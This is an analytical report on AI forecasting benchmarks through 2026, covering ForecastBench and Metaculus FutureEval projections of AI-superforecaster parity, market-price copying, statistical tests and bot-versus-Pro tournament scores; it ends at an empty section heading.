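Copying the market price also cannot bring a model level with the superforecasters. Forecasters on ForecastBench see a price from ten days before the forecasts are due, while the difficulty correction uses the price on the due date. Dominus found that the older price has a Brier score 0.008 worse than the newer one. The superforecasters were 0.017 better than the newer price (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035), so a model that copied the older price exactly would be about 0.025 behind them on market questions. A trend made up of models that are learning to copy should therefore flatten out before parity. Extending it in a straight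 line assumes that models will start to improve on the price they are given.

The superforecasters saw the market price too, since the human survey included it in all 90 market questions. One superforecaster wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. The comparison is fair in the sense that both sides started from the same price and were scored on how they used it.

Bastani and colleagues used the Baseline leaderboard to see how models do without the market price. Models there were improving by 0.036 points a year on market questions, more than twice as fast as on the Tournament leaderboard. The researchers considered this the better measure of real progress.

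The faster pace doesn't bring parity any closer, because models without the market price start from much lower scores. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own runs of the same models on the same questions, with and without the price. The median run scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than answering 50% to everything, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9, so the typical model lost accuracy by departing from the market.

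The two rates are also not strictly comparable. According to Dominus, the Baseline leaderboard estimates the difficulty of market questions from other forecasters' results, whereas the Tournament leaderboard uses the market's error. Some of the yearly gain of 0.036 may also come from more recent knowledge rather than better judgment, because newer models have usually been trained on more recent text.

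Outside teams also benefited from market prices. Cassi's system compares its finished forecast with the market's and, if the two are far apart, prompts a language model to reconsider the forecast. In January, Bastani and colleagues reported that this step improved Cassi's overall score by nearly 0.01. Since the step applies only to market questions, which make up half of the score, the gain on those questions must have been close to 0.02. Without it, Cassi would have been about 0.027 behind the superforecasters overall instead of 0.017.

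Murphy tested how much these systems add to information that anyone could look up. He built a baseline without a language model, which used the market price for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions. On 400 questions from the rounds of 26 October and 9 November 2025, the baseline had a Brier Index of 69.9 and Cassi had 70.8. Grok took part only in the October round, where it scored 70.5 and the baseline scored 69.0. Neither system was significantly better than the baseline. On market questions alone, Grok was 1.9 points worse than the market price, but that difference was not significant either.

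Murphy's own system did beat the baseline significantly, by 3.4 points. He ran it after the outcomes were known, with filters to keep later information out of its searches. If the filters missed any of it, the system had an easier test than the live entries. A second model checked the search results and flagged 1.5% of them as containing information from after the forecast date.

These results support a practical objection to the projected date. One reader who had been excited by the projection wanted AI to forecast questions that nobody else had thought to ask. A system that needs a human crowd's forecast first can't do that, and the reader judged it about a tenth as useful. The reader still expected true parity eventually, but would now base that belief on general expectations about AI rather than on the benchmark's trend.

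The objection is strong for market questions, but it does not affect the June 2026 date for dataset questions, which have no crowd forecast. Dataset questions come from fixed templates, such as whether the number of riots in the Philippines over 30 days will exceed the average for the past year. A model can do well on them by looking up past values and working out how often the series rises. A new question about, say, a coalition government usually has neither a market price nor a long data series. ForecastBench's closest test of that case is the market questions on its Baseline leaderboard, where models were improving fastest but were also furthest from matching superforecasters.

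## What happened on ForecastBench in 2026

In 2026, AI systems matched the superforecasters' scores on both halves of ForecastBench, close to the projected dates, but apparently not yet on the benchmark as a whole. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, a month earlier than Bastani and colleagues had projected. On market questions, Dominus dates the first crossing to 29 June, when a system from the company Cassi AI was ahead of the superforecasters. The projected date for that crossing was March in the October 2025 projection and August in the January update.

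The date of 29 June probably reflects the leaderboard's rules, which let a new entry appear no sooner than 50 days after a ForecastBench round. The entry's name, Cassi-2026-05-10, contains the date of a round 50 days earlier, so the forecasts behind Cassi's lead began on 10 May.

The superforecasters still led overall. On 6 July their median forecast ranked first with a Brier Index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod (2026), a company with its own entry on the board. Ten days later the Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by the forecaster de Neufville (2026), shows that the superforecasters were still in the top row of the score table posted with the announcement.

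Nobody appears to have announced an overall crossing since then. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 19 November essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans. He had recently talked to people at the Institute, but his ForecastBench evidence is still the July announcement, which supports "equal" better than "beat".

### Ahead on each half, behind on the whole

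AI systems could lead superforecasters on both types of question and still trail them overall because a different system led on each type. Cassi was ahead on market questions but behind overall. The two types count equally, so it must have trailed on dataset questions by more than it led on market questions.

Other companies had the best results on dataset questions. ForecastBench has a preliminary leaderboard that ranks new entries on these questions alone. An entry appears on it once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after submission. By mid-July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard. The top three came from Torchcast, which combines models it trained itself with commercial ones.

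The Institute expects many of these entries to stay ahead because its analysis suggests that early rankings are stable. However, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard in March, and three of them had fallen back below by mid-April. Good Judgment attributed this to noise in a small sample.

A lead for 17 entries is stronger evidence than a lead for four, but the 17 results are not independent. Some entries share a developer, many answered the same questions, and all are compared with the same human score. If the superforecasters were a little unlucky in 2024, every entry looks better by comparison.

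### What "statistically indistinguishable" covers

The Institute compared each leading system with the superforecasters in a one-sided bootstrap test. The p-value is the chance of seeing a superforecaster lead at least as large as the observed one if the two sides were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry. All four values are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test did not reject equal accuracy for any of these systems.

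That doesn't show the systems were as accurate as the superforecasters. A p-value of 0.14 is mild evidence that the superforecasters were more accurate, since an equally accurate system would fall at least that far behind only about one time in seven. If the errors are roughly normal, the xAI and DeepMind entries were about one standard error behind, and Cassi about a quarter of one.

A system can be inside the superforecasters' confidence interval and still trail them by a sizeable gap. Lightning Rod's entry, Foresight-v3, had a Brier Index of 67.7 on 6 July, and the company counted it among the systems inside the interval. Its Brier score was about 0.010 worse than the superforecasters', which is more than seven months of progress at the projected rate of 0.016 a year.

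The test is weak because the superforecasters' score covers only 521 resolved dataset questions and 57 resolved market questions. The two sets count equally, so the smaller market set contributes most of the uncertainty. AI systems keep answering new questions, but this only makes their own scores more precise. A system would probably need to lead the superforecasters by about 0.010 overall before the test could show that it was better. At the same rate of improvement, it would reach that lead more than seven months after the crossing.

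Cassi trailed the superforecasters by a quarter of a standard error, probably 0.001 or 0.002 Brier points, which was a much smaller gap than Foresight-v3's. Its autumn 2025 entry had trailed them by 0.017. At the trend rate of improvement, 0.016 a year, the gap would still have been about 0.008 in May 2026. Cassi seems to have improved faster than the trend, although the difference is only about one standard error.

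### How the leading systems work

Both Cassi and xAI entered scaffolded systems. The xAI entry that Bastani and colleagues described in January averaged eight forecasts from Grok 4.20, which had search and code tools. Cassi's pipeline has more steps, and in the last one a language model reviews any forecast far from the market price.

Cassi had entered the system both with and without that market review, and the review improved the overall score by nearly 0.01. By July, Cassi had improved how the system gathers and organises information and connected it to more data sources, but the overall design was similar. If the market review still helped as much, the system without it would have been about 0.011 behind the superforecasters, roughly level with Foresight-v3.

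Cassi does not statistically adjust its final probabilities, because it found that current models are already broadly well calibrated. Events they call 70% likely, for example, happen about 70% of the time. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, describes another scaffolded system that does make a statistical correction for the models' biases, after searching the news and using a supervisor model to reconcile conflicting forecasts. In November 2025, eight months before the Institute's announcement, the report claimed accuracy equal to that of superforecasters on ForecastBench.

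The dates projected in October 2025, however, were for base models that were given the market price. Cassi's result shows that AI could reach the superforecasters' market score by May 2026, but it doesn't directly test that trend line. It is a fairer test of the January update, which extended a trend ending with xAI's scaffolded Grok 4.20 entry. Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems and expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026, close to the November date that the October projection gave for base models. He gives no data for the six-month gap, and because of the 50-day wait, his prediction can't be checked on ForecastBench until early 2027.

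### Two-year-old human forecasts

Good Judgment objected to the July announcement mainly because the AI systems keep improving, while the superforecasters' answers date from a single exercise in July 2024. In April, it had also criticised the panel for limited teamwork and updating, and for having only about eight superforecasters answer each question. Good Judgment's own basic projects use at least 16, who revise their forecasts as news comes in and have colleagues assigned to challenge them. The company sells those projects, but its point about team size is reasonable, since a median of 16 forecasts is usually a little more accurate than a median of eight.

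The Institute concedes part of this in its announcement, noting that it last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, that scores may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results are "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

The age of the forecasts causes different problems for the two types of question. On dataset questions, the comparison runs through several generations of models, so errors can build up. Developers have also had two years to study the question templates and data sources, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. A system built to look up the right data series and calculate how often it rises therefore has an advantage over the superforecasters.

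On market questions, the benchmark compares each forecaster with the market price at the time, so it doesn't rely on a chain of older models. It does assume that the markets of 2024 and 2026 were equally hard to beat. If prices have become more accurate, perhaps because traders now use AI, the superforecasters had less accurate prices to beat and Cassi's lead understates its skill. If the newer questions come from thinner markets with less accurate prices, the lead overstates it.

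The two sides also disagree about what market questions test. The Institute considers them the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment replied that some are really dataset questions, citing the Institute's own examples, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus found another limitation, which is that about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the price is 3% and the event doesn't happen, the market's squared error is only 0.0009, so a forecaster can improve on it by almost nothing. Most of any forecaster's advantage must come from the other half of the questions or from rare unexpected outcomes.

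### Many entries and one winner

Another objection comes from a participant in one of the Institute's surveys, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

Suppose 20 systems are each one standard error worse than the superforecasters, and their scores vary independently. Each has a 16% chance of appearing to be ahead, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or about 97%. Real entries share some questions and underlying models, so their errors are correlated and the true chance is lower, but it could still be high.

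Cassi probably didn't win purely by luck, because it was already one of the two best AI entries in January and March. But luck could explain why it was slightly ahead of the superforecasters on market questions instead of slightly behind. In August, Cassi scored 76.6 on the Brier Index for those questions, and the superforecasters scored 75.6. In Brier scores, the lead was 0.0047, and Dominus's intervals for the two sides imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference. If the two were equally accurate, Cassi would lead by at least that much about 35% of the time.

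An anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions in July. This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but ForecastBench compared both entries with the same 57 human answers.

### Beating the market price

Dominus asked whether anyone on ForecastBench does better than the market. The August analysis introduced a "copier line", the score of a forecaster who submits the market price given in the prompt. The line was 70.9, about five points below both Cassi and the superforecasters. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the line.

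Dominus also ran a stricter test on 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Each entry's score was its average squared error minus the market's, so a score below zero means the entry beat the market. Dominus resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to get an interval around its score.

For 437 entries, the whole interval was on the wrong side of zero, which means they did significantly worse than the market. Only two were significantly better:

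| | Average error compared with the market | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi (May 2026 entry) | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

With so many tests, a couple of apparent winners could be luck. Even if none of the 90 entries that had not clearly lost to the market had any real advantage, about two should have come out ahead by chance. Dominus therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth one with 0.05 × k / 527. After this correction, 442 entries were worse than the market and none were better. (The number of losers rises slightly because the threshold loosens when there are many clear cases.)

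The conclusion that most entries lose to the market seems well supported, but Dominus overstates it by writing that 442 entries did worse than the price they were "handed". The test uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the price in the prompt was ten days older and about 0.008 less accurate. An entry that copied its prompt perfectly would therefore lose this test if it answered enough questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 were above the copier line, although Dominus did not test how many of those leads could be due to luck.

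Cassi's advantage grows to about 0.030 against the older price, compared with 0.025 for the superforecasters. But a system that can search the web may find the current price, so the newer price is probably the fairer standard for Cassi.

The finding that nobody reliably beats the market is weaker. With 2,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, but a single winner among 527 entries would need a p-value of 0.05 / 527, or about 0.0001, to count as significant. No system could pass alone, however good it was, because at least six would have to reach the minimum p-value together. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 was well above the threshold anyway, so more resamples would not have changed the result. But a correction this strict, applied to samples of perhaps 50 or 60 questions, would miss most systems with a real but modest advantage.

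Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values for Cassi and the superforecasters still deserve attention, because other people had named both before the analysis. This argument works for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but it is weaker for Cassi. The Institute singled out Cassi because it had the top market score, and the August test probably included many of the same questions. A clean test would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement. The evidence that the superforecasters beat the market is therefore more trustworthy than the evidence that Cassi did, even though Cassi's p-value is smaller.

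#### Losing to the market while adding information

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still know something that the market doesn't. Here is an invented example with two questions:

| | Event that happens | Event that does not happen | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 90% | 50% | 0.130 |
| Model | 50% | 30% | 0.170 |
| Average of the two | 70% | 40% | 0.125 |

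*AIA Forecaster* reports that its system did clearly worse than the market consensus on a set of questions from heavily traded prediction markets, but that averaging the two gave a better forecast than the consensus alone. An entry below Dominus's line may therefore still be useful.

There is more direct evidence that base models add very little to the market price. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) analyzed 370,972 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds. It first predicted outcomes from the market price alone, then added a model's forecast and measured how much the fit improved, correcting for the small improvement that adding any variable tends to produce.

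Combining the models' forecasts with the price gave the actual outcome about 0.1% more probability than the price alone did (a gain of about 0.001 on a logarithmic scale), and this gain did not increase between 2024 and 2026. For the superforecasters, the gain was roughly 9% (about 0.09 on the same scale). The superforecaster figure comes from 23 people in one round, who could read recent news that most of the models did not have, so the true difference in judgment may be smaller.

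These results fit Dominus's finding that most entries lose to the market, but they mainly concern ForecastBench's own runs of base models. Vaticinus Research, which itself develops forecasting systems, found somewhat higher gains for outside systems with search and other tools, such as Cassi, but considered that result fragile.

Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether the top systems forecast independently or just repackage market prices. By Dominus's figures, copying even the newest price would have scored 72.3 in August, well below Cassi's 76.6, so copying alone can't explain Cassi's score. But Cassi still starts from the market price on these questions, and its result doesn't show how well it would do where no market exists.

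Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The newspaper's AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters beat the market in September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, compared with the market's low 90s. That one success is weak evidence, because when the event happens, a 92% forecast scores only 0.006 Brier points worse than a perfect one. The Federal Reserve makes about eight rate decisions a year, so the whole test covers only around 14.

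### The next superforecaster round

The Institute promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values instead of a yes-or-no probability. As of early December, it does not seem to have published results from that round.

If superforecasters and current systems answer the same questions, the Institute will no longer need to use older models to compare them. Good Judgment thinks repeating the 2024 design would only produce another comparison that goes out of date. It wants a continuing competition in which forecasters can update their answers and decision-makers choose the questions.

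Sample size may be a bigger obstacle. If Cassi's true lead on market questions is the 0.0047 measured in August, each side would need roughly 1,500 resolved market questions to establish it, or fewer if both answered the same ones. The 2024 survey had 90 market questions, and 57 of them had resolved two years later. Another round of that size could reveal a large gap between superforecasters and AI, but a small one would probably be statistically insignificant. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistically insignificant gap on Metaculus, where the Pro forecasters finished the summer 2026 season 0.26 points ahead of the bots.

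## The Metaculus model trend and its mid-2027 date

Metaculus projects that language models using a news search and one simple prompt will overtake its Pro forecasters around June 2027. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus calls this a "naive linear extrapolation" and gives no interval. The data come from the model leaderboard of FutureEval, Metaculus's programme for measuring AI forecasting. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, adjusted the trend for scaffolded systems and estimated a date around the end of 2026.

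### How FutureEval scores a model

Metaculus runs all major models on most of its open questions. Every model gets the same prompt, which contains the question, background, the rules for resolving it and a summary of recent news, but not the crowd's forecast. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes.

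Like ForecastBench, FutureEval compares models that answered different questions through models that answered both sets. It calculates each model's skill score from head-to-head scores on shared questions, with GPT-4o set at zero by convention. If one model beats GPT-4o by 10 points on the questions they share, and a newer model beats that model by 5 points on later questions, the newer model's skill score is about 15, even if it shares no questions with GPT-4o. FutureEval counts a model's forecasts only for a year after its first one, because accuracy tends to fall as training data go out of date.

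The chart shows human scores as two horizontal lines, one for the Pros and one for the crowd. On a version of the leaderboard whose newest models date from December 2025, Metaculus scores the Pros at 36.00 and the crowd at 22.38. Both lines are running averages over all the questions that humans and bots have both answered, so they can move too.

The Pro line relies on only about 100 questions per tournament. One was whether China's youth unemployment rate would be above 18% in August 2024. The Pros put the chance at 6% and the bots at 62%, and the rate did exceed 18%. That question was worth about 234 points to the bots, which alone would reduce the Pros' lead by 0.6 points in an average over 400 questions.

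### From 16 points to June 2027

Claude Opus 4.5 led the models with 19.54, which is 16.46 points behind the Pros. A gap of that size means that the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability that the model gave it. The best models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so closing the gap takes

16.46 / 0.9 = 18.3 months.

The projection's 18 months run from late November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, because the chart plots scores against release dates. That puts the projected date around June 2027. Counting from May 2026, when Metaculus published the projection, would give November 2027.

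Metaculus fits the trend only to "frontier models", the ones that pushed up the best score. Starting from GPT-4o, these models near the top of the leaderboard each set a new high:

| Model | Released | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0 |
| o3 (high reasoning) | April 2025 | 14.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (high reasoning) | September 2025 | 14.91 |
| GPT-5.1 (high reasoning) | November 2025 | 16.07 |
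| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 18.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (high reasoning) | November 2025 | 19.54 |

A straight line through these six data points rises by 0.94 points a month and reaches 36 in late June 2027, almost exactly the published result. Metaculus's own fit may include other models from 2024 with lower scores.

The trend line depends heavily on GPT-4o. Removing Opus 4.5 moves the crossing by only a month, to late July 2027. Removing GPT-4o leaves a line that rises by about 0.5 points a month and doesn't reach 36 until around the start of 2029. The models gained 14.5 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, then only 5 points in the next 7 months. GPT-4o answers straight away, while o3 reasons at length first. Much of the trend may therefore come from a single change in how models work.

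That doesn't make 2029 the better estimate, because five models released over seven months are too few to give a reliable slope, especially when three came out within two weeks of each other. But the June 2027 date assumes that there will be more improvements as large as the switch to reasoning.

The amount of reasoning also matters within a single model. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. For GPT-5.1 the difference was 6.8 points (11.3 against 4.6), equal to more than seven months of progress on the trend line.

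### Whether newer models are on the line

The spring tournament also casts doubt on the starting point. Metaculus compared 65 of its own bots on questions from January to April 2026. GPT-5.1 came first, and neither version of Opus 4.5 made the top 12. If GPT-5.1's leaderboard score of 16.07 better represents the best plain model of November 2025, the gap to the Pros was 20 points and the projected crossing moves to September 2027.

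Many new models did not improve on older ones. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, averaged 8.6 points at its higher reasoning setting in that comparison, and o3, eight months older, averaged 8.5. At 0.9 points a month, GPT-5.2 should have been about seven points ahead. This is consistent with a trend based only on record-setting models. But when most releases set no record, the trend depends on a few high scores, some of which are partly luck. The 95% interval around GPT-5.1's spring average extends about four points each way, or more than four months of progress.

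The next model to set a record, Google's Gemini 3.1, was roughly on the trend line. According to Astral Codex Ten, it was the best model on the chart in May 2026 and was approaching the crowd's score. A line that reaches 36 points in June 2027 would be at 21 to 22 points, just below the crowd's score, in early 2026, when Gemini 3.1 came out.

For models released since the spring, there are only rough figures. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, from the summer of 2026, puts the best plain model at about 20, the crowd at 25, the best specialised system at 30 and professional superforecasters at 35. It calls all of these approximate and some of them guesses. The trend line would be at 27 for a model released in August, so a score of 20 looks low. However, the 20 may well belong to a model released months earlier, because a new model gets a score only after enough of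 its questions resolve. There is no sign that the latest models are above the line, but these figures can't show whether they are on it or below it.

In the same essay, Alexander considers whether accuracy will level off once AI reaches the best humans. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will continue far beyond them, and his rough estimates of the highest achievable score range from 56 to 85. Such a ceiling would not delay the June 2027 date, because the Pros' score shows that 36 is possible. It matters more for a stricter standard, such as matching the world's best forecasting team working under ideal conditions, which Alexander estimates would score 40 to 50. At 0.9 points a month, plain models would match that team four to 16 months after June 2027, between autumn 2027 and autumn 2028.

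### Adjusting the date for scaffolding

Metaculus bases its nine-month value for scaffolding on the fall 2025 tournament, where the best scaffolded bots led the plain version by 5 to 11 points. Both ran GPT-5, so the model can't explain the lead. The tournament's prize winners called a language model about 28 times per question on average, compared with seven for the others, usually to research, forecast, criticise the forecast and combine several answers.

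Subtracting nine months from June 2027 gives September 2026 as the date when a well-built scaffolded system should match the Pros. The full range of 5 to 11 points gives dates from June to December 2026.

In July 2026, Alexander made a similar calculation in Astral Codex Ten, but started from the chart:

1. He extended the trend line for plain models to July 2026. He doesn't give the value, but it must have been about 23.
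2. He added nine months of progress, or about 8 points, for scaffolding, which gave 31.
3. The Pros were at 36, so 5 points remained. At 0.9 points a month, that takes between five and six months.

This puts parity around the end of 2026, three months later than the date found by subtracting nine months from Metaculus's. The dates differ because a line reaching 36 in June 2027 would have been at 26 in July 2026, while Alexander's value is 23. He used a later chart, which included Gemini 3.1, and its fitted line may have been lower. Extended at the same rate, his value implies that plain models will match the Pros in September 2027.

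Alexander thought his estimate might be too cautious, because the nine-month figure was about nine months old and several people in the field had told him it was too low. The summer scores of 20 for plain models and 30 for specialised systems support their view, since ten points corresponds to 11 months on the trend. But the higher score came from a chart to which Dan Schwarz had added the scaffolded systems, and he works at FutureSearch, which sells a system of this kind.

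Alexander put the lag at nine to 12 months in July and at six months in November. The Metaculus trend doesn't support his end-of-2026 date for plain models. Even the earlier version of the trend line reaches about 31 in December 2026, five points short of the Pros.

The two could still both be right, because they may describe different things. Alexander writes about ChatGPT and Claude, which can now run their own searches and follow up on what they find. FutureEval gives a model one batch of news and one prompt. If ChatGPT and Claude now do part of what a scaffold does, they could match the Pros well before a model on FutureEval's fixed prompt does.

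### Whether the two gains add up

These adjusted dates assume that a scaffold adds the same eight points to any model, but its value seems to have changed a great deal. In early 2025, Wilson and Bash concluded that scaffolding brought only marginal gains. In the next tournament, Metaculus's plain o3 bot came second out of 96. The best plain bot then fell to 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus sees a clear shift since the fall in how well models use a scaffold. If scaffolds are becoming more valuable, scaffolded systems are improving by more than 0.9 points a month, and a fixed nine-month adjustment sets the date too late.

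Those rankings do not clearly show that scaffolding became more valuable, because the entrants were also changing models. Wilson and Bash noted that most participants in early 2025 avoided the leading model, o1, because of its cost, so good scaffolds on weaker models were competing with a plain bot on a stronger one. By the fall, 34 of 39 developers who answered a survey used a frontier model, and Metaculus found that scaffolding then made much more difference. It may have helped just as much earlier. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) states that the nine-month figure holds "only on top of the right model", a condition that Alexander's calculation leaves out.

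In spring 2026 the bias was in the opposite direction. Nine of the ten highest-ranked developers in the survey used GPT-5.4, while Metaculus's best plain bot used the older GPT-5.1, so newer models account for some of the scaffolded bots' lead. The plain bot ranked just outside the top 10% of the field, as it had in the fall.

Some of the gains from scaffolding should also shrink as models improve. Platt scaling, a common step, uses past forecasts to correct probabilities that are consistently too extreme or too cautious. Metaculus found that it improved the Brier scores of early-2025 bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, as much as the best base models on ForecastBench were gaining in a year. A model that is already well calibrated would gain almost nothing from it.

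Luck probably inflates the fall estimate as well, because Metaculus measured the top five bots' lead on the same questions it used to rank them. A developer who builds a decent scaffold should expect a smaller lead.

The spring tournament offers a rough check on the total. For late February 2026, adding eight points to Metaculus's trend puts a good scaffolded bot 6 points behind the Pros, and adding them to Alexander's lower line puts it 9 behind. Metaculus picked the top bot using one set of questions and compared it with the Pro team on another, which removes most of the luck in choosing a winner. The bot scored −4.5, better than either estimate. The margin of error for a single bot on 99 questions is several points, so this result can't show which line is more accurate, but adding the eight points was not too optimistic.

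### Why the date is later than ForecastBench's

The projections for plain models differ by seven months, and almost everything about the tests differs too:

| | FutureEval | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Written by people; yes-or-no, numeric and multiple-choice | Yes-or-no only; half generated from data series, half from markets and forecasting platforms |
| News in the prompt | Yes | No |
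| Market or crowd forecast in the prompt | No | Yes, on market questions |
| Forecasts per answer | Five, combined | One |
| Human standard | Pro forecasters, updated with each tournament | Superforecasters surveyed in July 2024 |
| Projected date | June 2027 | November 2026 |

Metaculus attributes part of the gap between the dates to these methods. News and repeated forecasts should both help the models on FutureEval and, on their own, would make its date earlier. Its date is later, so other differences must outweigh the effect of these two.

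One reason is probably that models on FutureEval have no market price to copy. Another may be the question types, since the Pros' lead over bots in 2025 was larger on numeric and multiple-choice questions, which ForecastBench doesn't have. The Pros also have up-to-date news, three days for each tournament question and a comment section where they can discuss it.

Metaculus's June 2027 date is inside ForecastBench's original interval, which runs to January 2028. The March 2026 refit moved ForecastBench's date to March 2027, only three months before Metaculus's. The Metaculus projection has no interval, so the gap could easily be noise.

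The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 parity announcement was about scaffolded systems, so it is fairer to compare it with September 2026, the Metaculus date after the nine-month adjustment. Even then, the Institute's standard for parity was easier to meet than a crossing.

Good Judgment points out that Metaculus's tournaments include only short-term questions, so the June 2027 date, like ForecastBench's, is weak evidence of when models will match superforecasters at long-range forecasting.

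## Bots against Pro forecasters in live tournaments, 2024 to 2026

Metaculus has compared its Pro forecasters with the best bots in six tournament seasons, and the Pros have scored better every time. Their lead was 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.26 points in the summer of 2026. Both sides answer the same questions, but only about 100 each season.

### How a season works

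The spring 2026 season had 297 scored questions and 173 bots. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Metaculus opened a new question to the bots every two hours and gave them 90 minutes to answer.

Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, which Metaculus chose at random. They had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts, but Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots. The bots had 90 minutes at the end of the three days, so both sides could see roughly the same news.

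Metaculus ranks the bots by their total peer score on the questions that the Pros do not answer and takes the top ten as the bot team. Because the selection uses separate questions, luck in it doesn't carry over into the comparison. Metaculus then combines each side's forecasts into one, using the median on yes-or-no questions, and computes the head-to-head score.

In 2024, the rule also set the size of the bot team, which had nine members in the third quarter but only one in the fourth, because the leading bot, pgodzinai, scored better alone than with any teammates. The −8.9 for the fourth quarter therefore compares ten Pros with a single bot. Phil Godzin, a software engineer, had built pgodzinai in less than 40 hours.

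### Six scores

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes-or-no |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | Yes-or-no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes-or-no, numeric, multiple-choice |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes-or-no, numeric, multiple-choice |
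| Fall 2025 | no Pro comparison | | |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | Yes-or-no, numeric, multiple-choice |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 | Yes-or-no, numeric, multiple-choice |

The summer interval is inferred from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. A lead of 0.26 points with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The p-value for the change since spring, 0.784, implies nearly the same standard error.

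For a sense of scale, if every event had a true chance of 50% and the Pros always forecast that, a bot that randomly forecast 30% or 70% would average about −9. A bot that randomly forecast 21% or 79% would average about −20, and one that forecast 42% or 58% would average about −1.25.

Metaculus ran a bot tournament in fall 2025 but has no Pro score for it, so nothing shows how the two sides compared between June 2025 and January 2026. The spring 2026 season ended in mid-April, but Metaculus did not publish the score until 2 September, when Wilson (2026) called the change dramatic in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. In May, Metaculus was still describing the Pros' lead as large in every season. People arguing in July about whether AI had caught up with superforecasters therefore did not have the most relevant tournament result.

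The bots' score has never been above zero, so they have never outscored the Pros. But the difference was not statistically significant in either 2026 season.

The average of the two 2026 seasons, weighted by precision, is about −1, with an interval from −4 to 2. That could be called a tie if a gap of five points is too small to matter, but not if a gap of two points is important.

### Lines through the series

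These scores make a good test of extrapolation, because anyone could have fitted a line after each season and waited for the next one. The table puts each score at the middle of its season and fits an ordinary straight line:

| Scores used | Change per quarter | Date at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| First two | +2.4 | October 2025 |
| First three | −3.2 | never |
| First four | −3.5 | never |
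| First five | +1.4 | April 2027 |
| All six | +1.8 | October 2026 |

The bots gained 2.4 points between the first two seasons and had 8.9 left to gain. At that rate, the remaining gain would take 8.9 / 2.4 = 3.7 quarters. Counted from mid-November 2024, that gives October 2025 as the first projected date.

Two seasons later, the trend had reversed, and a line fitted to all four scores showed the bots losing 3.5 points a quarter. Extending that line to spring 2026 would have put them about 31 points behind the Pros, but they were actually 1.25 points behind.

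The line through two points came much closer, implying a bot lead of about 3 points in spring 2026, but this was luck. The same line implied a score of −4 for the second quarter of 2025, when the bots scored −20. Given the intervals around the first two scores, the true change between them could have been anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 17.

Four scores were still too few to establish that the bots were falling further behind. The 95% interval for the slope runs from a loss of about 8 points a quarter to a gain of about 1. A constant score of −15 falls within the intervals for all four scores, and Metaculus said at the time that it could not tell the direction of the trend.

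Even if the bots had gained on the Pros as fast as the best plain models were improving on Metaculus's leaderboard, the tournament scores would often have shown little or no improvement. The leaderboard rate was about 0.9 points a month, or 8 points over the nine months between the first and fourth seasons, and the standard error of the difference between those two seasons is about 7 points.

With the spring 2026 score added, the line through the five points reaches zero in April 2027, although the bots were almost level with the pros 14 months earlier. The scores stayed low for four seasons and then jumped, so a straight line fits them poorly and passes about five points below the latest one. Adding the summer score moves the date forward by six months, even though Wilson found no significant change between spring and summer.

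### Why the gap closed

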